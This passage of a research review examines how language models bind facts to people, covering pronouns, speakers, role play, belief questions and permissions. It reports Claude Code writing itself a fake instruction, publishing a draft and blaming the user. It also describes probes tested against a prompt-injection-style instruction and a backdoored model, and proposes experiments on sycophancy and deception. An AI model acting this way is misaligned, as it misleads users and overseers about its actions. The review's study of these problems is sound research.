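$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

Here $g$ is the pronoun bound to the technician in the text, $r$ is the most recent pronoun and $s$ is the stereotypical one. The table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched the models' output after patching, where 1 is a perfect match.

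| Model | All three | Without binding | Binding only | Recency only | Stereotype only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.856 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.898 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.928 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

The paper concludes that recency and stereotype account for most of the signal and that binding adds little. The table only weakly supports this. In OLMo-2-32B, any one of the three influences alone scores at least 0.98, so the measure hardly distinguishes between them. In OLMo-2-13B, the formula does better without binding, even though the full version could have matched the smaller one by setting $w_G$ to zero, so differences of about 0.02 may come from the fitting. The formula also gives recency and stereotype a separate weight for each pronoun but gives binding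 only one, which puts binding at a disadvantage.

Removing attention heads gave clearer results, though with only 50 test examples. Removing 11 heads that seem to retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads cut it by only 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single head associated with repeating pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. The model therefore probably already had the right pronoun available, and at least some of these errors seem to come from competing cues rather than a missing binding.

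*GRUFF* (2026) ran a similar test in German, where grammatical gender gives an extra clue about which pronoun is right. Adding a second person still lowered performance dramatically, and the vast majority of errors repeated that person's pronoun. Swapped bindings would produce these errors, but so would a tendency to repeat recent words.

Written reasoning helps less with keeping characters apart than with tracking changing facts. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, reports that thinking step by step makes models without reasoning training worse at reasoning about pronouns. Models with reasoning training do better, but only slightly better than random.

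When a pronoun could refer to several people, the model has to detect the ambiguity before it can bind anything. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (2025) found that models don't detect ambiguous plural pronouns unless the prompt tells them to. *Correct-Detect* (2025) found a trade-off between resolving clear pronouns correctly and detecting ambiguous ones. These coreference problems would remain even if binding were perfect.

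#### Similar names

*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether models can recognize the same person from the history of the Mongol world under names in different languages and scripts. The test included seven pairs of nearly identical names chosen to be misleading, and every generative model got all seven wrong when it saw only the names. When given evidence from historical sources, models scored 88% to 100% on 98 other cross-language items.

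The errors on the misleading pairs are not binding errors, because the prompts gave no facts to bind. Some pairs used the same name for two different people. The high scores with evidence suggest that models can usually separate people when the text gives facts about them.

AI agents that use contacts and calendars face a similar problem. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) uses "binding" to mean matching a name in a request, such as "Alex", to a particular person. It proposes that an agent act only if the best match scores above a threshold and is clearly ahead of the second best, and otherwise ask the user. An agent could choose the wrong Alex even if it had kept every Alex's details separate.

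#### Who said what

In group conversations, a model may have to remember both who made a statement and whom it was about. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested this with 43 invented groups of 4 to 30 people and 1,031 questions. It focused on memory systems, which save facts from past conversations outside the language model so it can look them up later.

Four existing memory systems scored between 0.12 and 0.18 overall, compared with 0.37 when GPT-4o-mini received the full conversation. One cause was that the systems could file a remark about someone else under the person who made it. A new system that files facts under the person they are about raised the score on attribution questions to 0.78, from between 0.25 and 0.46. The misattributions are in the stored records, so they aren't evidence about binding inside the model.

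The low score with the full conversation is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the conversations mostly hint at facts instead of stating them. Owolabi also cites a test on workplace conversations in which Gemini 3 Flash answered 26.5% of multi-step questions correctly with the full conversation and 88.4% with only the relevant passages. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding the evidence. But shorter passages contain fewer speakers to mix up, so interference between bindings could explain part of the gap.

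*One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested memory systems on 80,299 messages from 50 real group chats with an assistant. The best system was about as good as a model with the full history at recalling facts, but far worse at using them in its replies, especially when members' memories conflicted or the relevant facts were spread across members.

With recorded speech, a model also has to recognise voices. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested models in *M3-SLU* on more than 12,000 items from conversations and found that they usually captured what people said but often not who said it. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) found that leading speech models guess the speaker from the content rather than from the sound of the voice, which likely explains these errors. If so, the error happens before binding, because the model never identified the speaker.

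Users have also reported that Claude confuses its own messages with theirs. In Dwyer's post *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Claude found five typos in a draft, wrote a message saying they were intentional and telling itself to publish, then published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude said he had written the message. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) argues that this differs from ordinary hallucination.

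A simple explanation comes from a post by Young, who saw Claude Code write messages that began with "Human:" and then act on them. A model that writes a false user turn may later attribute it to the user because of the label. The mistake would then be in writing the label, and the later binding would be consistent with the text. These few anecdotes don't show how often this happens. This explanation is simpler than blaming the lack of a fixed user slot, since Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments were about the traits of described characters, and the model could represent the speaker in some other way.

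#### Long fiction

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. Another model, o4-mini, then searched the stories for contradictions, including changed names and appearances. In one story, a patient was named Michael Johnson in his file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Of these, facts and details |
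|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.224 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.184 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 0.630 |

The true rates are probably higher, because the automated search found only 55% of 1,000 errors planted to test it. Two professional novelists found 17%. Of the errors the search reported, 88% were real.

The categories don't distinguish traits that leak between characters from details that change for other reasons. If a character's blue eyes become green, the model may have given her another character's eye color, or it may have lost the original detail and invented a new one. Counting how often the wrong detail belongs to another character, and comparing that with the rate expected by chance, would help distinguish these cases.

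Contradictions tended to appear around the middle of the stories, but the original facts mostly came 15% to 30% of the way through. For confused names, the first name appeared on average 22% of the way through and the conflicting one at 34%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found vague position signals in the middle of long lists, but their result depends on where the original fact is, so the position of the contradictions isn't good evidence of the same effect in these stories.

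A story with a large cast could also exceed the number of bindings that a small model can hold. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* tested models with at most 12 billion parameters. Recall fell halfway to chance at a median of 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Further training to follow instructions didn't change this number in OLMo-2. The models in the story test are mostly much larger, so their contradictions may have other causes.

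#### Role play

When a model plays a character, facts the character shouldn't know can also leak in from the rest of the scene. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes that each contained a fact the character couldn't know. Each scene had a twin in which only that fact was different. The rate at which characters mentioned the twin's fact showed how often they would guess a hidden fact correctly.

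In 11 open models, characters used speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. Five of six closed models rarely did this, but changing the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points.

Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived, so they had kept track of who knew what. But when they wrote the character's lines, they still used information the character didn't have. This stopped when Zhang gave the model only what the character could observe.

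In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with knowledge from training. They had models play 40 real and fictional characters and asked them about things those characters couldn't know, such as modern inventions. The models often recognised that a question was outside the character's knowledge but answered it anyway. Better binding wouldn't fix this, because the models already distinguish the character's knowledge from their own.

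## What binding errors mean for reasoning about agents

As Zhang's role-play scenes showed, a model can go wrong about an agent without having bound anything wrongly. The argument from binding errors to bad reasoning about agents therefore needs some care:

1. To reason about several agents, a model has to attach each belief, goal, statement and permission to the right one.
2. Models do this with shared markers and with retrieval by order, by name or by pointer.
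3. These mechanisms fail under known conditions, such as long lists, changing facts, and sentences that put two bindings on one word.
4. So a model's conclusions about agents are less reliable under those conditions.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise is close to a truism, but many tests of reasoning about agents don't depend on it. You and colleagues give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is simply where the cake is, and a model that can't tell Amy from Dan gets it right. To detect such cases, they go through the chain (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and find the latest event $s_j$ that settles the answer at each step. The effective order of a question with $k$ names is the number of different events:

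$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k$$

The cake question has four names but an effective order of 1. In Hi-ToM, an older set of belief questions, only 3 of 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of 4. In ExploreToM, 6.6% of the second-order questions checked have an effective order of 2, so high scores on such tests are weak evidence that a model distinguishes between agents.

The second premise rests mostly on open models and templated text. Steele and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on text such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models represent both colours in the same few directions, which carry no tag for belief or reality. Separate directions at the question determine which colour the model gives. A model that wrongly answers "red" when asked what Anna believes may therefore have stored "blue" correctly.

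Real documents differ from templates in ways that could make binding easier or harder. Ordinary text repeats names and adds job titles that make people easier to tell apart, but it also has more people, more pronouns and longer gaps. The kinds of failure found with templates probably carry over to real documents better than the failure rates do.

The third premise should specify a date, because newer models have overcome some of these failures. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly handle the sentences with two bindings on one word that earlier models got wrong. Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes on simple stories about who saw what, while models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable. But other failures remain. Four models from 2026 averaged 20.0% on fourth-order questions with full effective order when they answered directly.

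Written reasoning also helps a good deal here. The same four models averaged 39.3% when they reasoned step by step (on the half of the questions written as prose) and 60.5% with extended thinking. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) argues that a model needs suitable intermediate records of how each agent's beliefs change, not just longer explanations.

Only a weak form of the conclusion follows. We can't infer from it how much less reliable the model becomes, or that binding causes most of the model's errors about agents.

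### Four places where an error can arise

Suppose an office assistant reads that Dana may approve payments and Eli may only request them. It could later name the wrong approver for four different reasons.

The model may have stored the binding wrongly, linking approval to Eli when it read the sentence. In that case, rephrasing the question won't help much, because the model will retrieve the same wrong link each time. Rewriting the text so that each permission has its own sentence might help.

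In an updating error, the text adds that Dana has handed her approval rights to Frank, but the assistant still answers "Dana". The original binding was right, and the remedy is to list the current approvers after each change. Revoking rights could cause more trouble, because models tend to mark an object removed from one box as gone from every box. "Revoke Dana's approval rights" might therefore make a model overlook Frank's as well, though nobody seems to have tested this with permissions.

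If the assistant has a directory of thirty employees, it may bind everything correctly but retrieve the entry next to Dana's when asked about Dana. Shortening the directory or repeating the relevant line beside the question should help. In practice, this retrieval error is hard to distinguish from an updating error, since *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models mostly combine changes only when they reach the question.

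Finally, the assistant may retrieve "Dana" but report "Eli" because the user has just insisted on Eli. Better binding would not fix this error. The remedy is to train the model to report the name it retrieved even when the user disagrees, or to compare its answer with its internal record. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a related gap in AI agents, which can often state what others believe but fail to use that information when deciding what to do.

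### Reading facts from activations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024; ICLR 2025) introduces a tool for comparing a model's internal record with its answers. The tool should convert "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) without prompting the model with questions.

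They tested the tool on Tulu-2-13b, an open model derived from Llama 2. Each text gave each of two people a country, a job and a favourite food, so the tool had six propositions to recover. It works in two stages.

The first stage finds the words. For each of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs, the researchers averaged the layer 20 vectors that represent that word and subtracted the average for all words of its kind, which gives one direction per word. Names, countries, foods and jobs each have their own probe. At every token, each probe picks the word of its kind whose direction has the highest dot product with the token's vector, or nothing if all the products fall below a threshold.

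The second stage pairs each job, country and food with the name that has the highest binding similarity to it. The tool outputs WorksAs because "nurse" is a job, not because it reads the relation.

#### Finding the binding directions

The earlier swap experiments gave the differences between markers but not a way to tell which name's marker matches which attribute's. Feng and colleagues found one by erasing the bindings and looking for changes that bring them back:

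1. They take a text about two people and two countries, and move the markers on both names to their midpoint. They do the same for the countries. The model can now only guess, so the right country has a probability of about 0.5.
2. They add a vector $x$ to the first name and subtract it from the second. They add a vector $y$ to the first country and subtract it from the second.
3. They measure $F(x,y)$, the probability of the right country, averaged over questions about both people.

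Changing only the names shouldn't help, because the two countries still carry the same marker. Changing only the countries fails for the same reason. $F$ rises only if $x$ and $y$ match, so to a first approximation

$$F(x,y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + x^\top H y, \qquad H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F$$

The matrix $H$ is part of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, ranks directions by how strongly they restore the binding. Feng and colleagues kept the top 50 of 5,120 and defined the binding similarity of two tokens from their layer 15 vectors:

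$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

In a toy case with a single direction of strength 2, Greg and "nurse" are both at +1 along it, and Laura and "physicist" are both at −1. Then $d$ is 4 for Greg and "nurse" and −4 for Greg and "physicist".

The researchers tested the directions by swapping them between people in texts about three people. This switched the bindings for every pair, although they had found the directions using only texts about two people. When they instead trained directions to produce such swaps, those directions worked for the first two people but failed between the second and third.

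#### Accuracy, and three settings where answers went wrong

The tool's training texts were all templates. For harder tests, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote the templated texts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The table compares the tool with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of propositions that are both true and in the output, divided by the number that are true, in the output, or both. A tool that found every word but paired them at random would get about three of six propositions right, for an overlap of 3/9, or 0.33.

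| Text | All six right: tool | All six right: asking | Overlap: tool | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
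| Spanish stories, model with a backdoor | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Much of the tool's trouble with Spanish comes from identifying words rather than binding them. It identified both foods correctly in only 58% of the Spanish stories. If its errors on the four kinds of word were independent, it would identify every word in about 35% of the stories, not far above the 26% it got completely right.

In the first of the three settings, the text began with "Always answer the opposite." The answers got much worse, but the tool's output hardly changed. This setup imitates a prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the text that a model reads. It is a mild test, though, because a model can follow such an instruction without misreading the story.

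In the second setting, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The tool still recovered most of the facts, but it got all six right in only 9% of the stories, down from 26% before the fine-tuning. An operator couldn't rely on the tool to correct individual answers.

The third setting was gender bias. In a typical text, a nurse and a CEO are in different countries, and the person in the nurse's country is male while the one in the CEO's country is female. The model's answers were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype. The tool had the same bias, but much less. So part of the bias affects the binding itself, and the internal record was more faithful than the answers but not fully faithful.

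#### What the tool can't read

The tool uses fixed word lists and three relations. Because it infers the relation from the kind of word, it can't distinguish "Greg was born in Peru" from "Greg lives in Peru". The grid that Dai and colleagues found separates such relations, and they propose using it for monitoring. A belief would be even harder to capture, since what Anna believes is itself a proposition.

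Another limit is that the contexts were small. In texts about three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third, even though swaps between them had worked. None of the three settings involved a model that misleads someone in pursuit of a goal, which is the case a safety monitor would most need to catch.

### How small errors add up

A question about a group may need many lookups. With five people and four facts about each, there are twenty. If a model gets each one right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is

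$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

To get all twenty right 95% of the time, it would need about 99.7% on each.

Dependence between lookups can raise or lower the chance that all twenty are right. If all twenty depend on one marker, they succeed or fail together, so all are right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that the model loses exactly one of the twenty facts in 40% of texts and none in the rest, and that each fact is equally likely to be the one lost. Each lookup is still right 98% of the time, but all twenty are right in only 60% of texts. So when each lookup is right 98% of the time, all twenty could be right in anywhere from 60% to 98% of texts.

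The results of Feng and colleagues allow a rough check of whether errors about two people are independent, though only for their tool and not for a model's own answers. In one test, the texts named Alice and Bob, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The tool got both countries right in 44% of texts, one right in about 44% and neither in about 12%. Independent errors at the same average accuracy would give almost the same split, at 43%, 45% and 12%.

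But when the researchers made the tool assign each country to a different person, it got both right in 76% of texts. Under that rule the two pairings are right or wrong together, whereas two independent lookups, each 76% accurate, would both succeed only 58% of the time. A model that uses such constraints could be much more accurate than the simple calculation suggests.

The calculation also covers only the lookups, not the final answer. Some errors are irrelevant to the question, and two can cancel out, as they did when Feng and Steinhardt swapped both kinds of marker. But in a chain of reasoning, picking the wrong person early on can make every later step wrong.

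### Recent tests with several agents

#### Beliefs

You et al. studied the errors that two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, make on nested questions. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter question, such as what Amy thinks instead of what Amy thinks Ben thinks. They then blocked attention to one paragraph of the story at a time. For these errors, blocking the paragraph that supported the answer to the shorter question usually had the largest effect (in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen), while blocking the paragraph with the right evidence had little effect.

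These look like retrieval errors: the model retrieves a belief from the story, but for the wrong chain of agents. If we count them as binding errors in a broad sense, binding could explain up to three quarters of Gemma's fourth-order errors and up to half of Qwen's. The true shares may be lower because the stories mention few places, so a guess can match the answer for a shorter chain by chance.

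The format of the question also matters more than a binding account would predict. On 900 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% when it answered in its own words and 92.4% when it chose from seven options. GPT-6 Sol improved only from 55.4% to 58.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. The options evidently didn't give the answer away to every model, so Claude had probably tracked much more of the story correctly than its open answers showed.

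You and colleagues also had each model write down who saw or heard what, then used an ordinary program to work out the answer from those records. Average fourth-order accuracy rose to 70.3% without extended thinking and 83.2% with it. When the models had to apply the program's rules to the records themselves, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, but Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 34.4% and 29.2% over all the prose questions.

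Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, used a similar division of labour on longer stories. GPT-4o turned each story into a list of actions, a program checked the actions and updated a record of the world, and GPT-4o answered from the record. They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning:

| Test | Step by step | With the record | People |
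|---|---|---|---|
| MuMa-ToM (several agents) | 41.8% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| MMToM-QA (one agent) | 61.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |

On MuMa-ToM, the record removed about 80% of the errors. Yi and colleagues conclude that models fail such tests mainly because of poor parsing and tracking rather than poor reasoning about beliefs.

That seems too strong, because the record includes who has seen each object and heard each remark, which is a large part of working out what someone believes. Scores on MMToM-QA also rose a lot, even though it has only one agent and therefore nobody to confuse that agent with. Most of that gain came on questions about goals, where scores rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, while scores on questions about beliefs rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%.

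Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the errors that remained across the two tests and traced 13 to a faulty record and 27 to faulty reasoning from a correct record. In one of the 27, Karen saw some chips and left them where they were, and the model inferred that she had been looking for chips. The 80% is therefore the most that binding could explain in MuMa-ToM, and the true share is probably well below it.

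Some failures don't involve binding between agents. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman changed the story so that the person would no longer be fooled, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that they would be. Later work traced many such errors to weak knowledge of how the world works, and spelling out the physical consequences fixed many of them.

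#### Statements and permissions

In recorded conversations, wrong-speaker errors become more prominent as models improve. *MSU-Bench* (2026) reports a wrong-speaker rate of 0.53 for MiMoAudio and 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash on its harder questions, while the weaker Qwen3-Omni more often answered "unknown". Many of these errors may arise before binding, when the model identifies the voice. Still, *HEAR Who Said What* found that training a model to attribute speech also improved its results on other multi-speaker tests, which supports the first premise.

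In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied permissions by testing 26 models on requests from several people with different levels of authority. In one example, a CEO orders a halt to model development and an engineer asks to continue it. Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The interfaces put everyone's messages into a single user turn, so only a label in the text showed who wrote each message.

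A model might follow the engineer because it attached the CEO's authority to the wrong request, or because it identified everyone's rank correctly but gave more weight to the more insistent message. Asking it to state each requester's rank before it decides would distinguish these explanations, at least roughly.

### An untested link to sycophancy and deception

Since a token can carry separate codes for two entities, a model could in principle represent its own view and the user's at the same time. This has led to the suggestion that such codes support sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) or deception, but there seems to be no direct test of this idea.

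One experiment would start with factual questions that a model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion. The user would then state a wrong answer, and researchers would keep the cases where the model switches to it. They would look for separate codes for the user's claim and the model's original answer at the same token, then change only the code for the user's claim.

If sycophancy depends on that code, the model should agree with the user less often after the edit but still be able to report what the user believes. If it can't, the edit has deleted the information. The controls would be random edits of the same size and edits to the code for an absent third person's claim. For deception, the researchers could make the same kind of edit in a game that rewards the model for giving another player a false belief, and check that its honest statements in the game stay the same.

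There are reasons to expect a negative result. Bogdan and Lindsey found no slot reserved for the user, and their model did not use the second code on some questions. Sycophancy also may not need two codes, because a model that only repeats the latest claim would look just as sycophantic.
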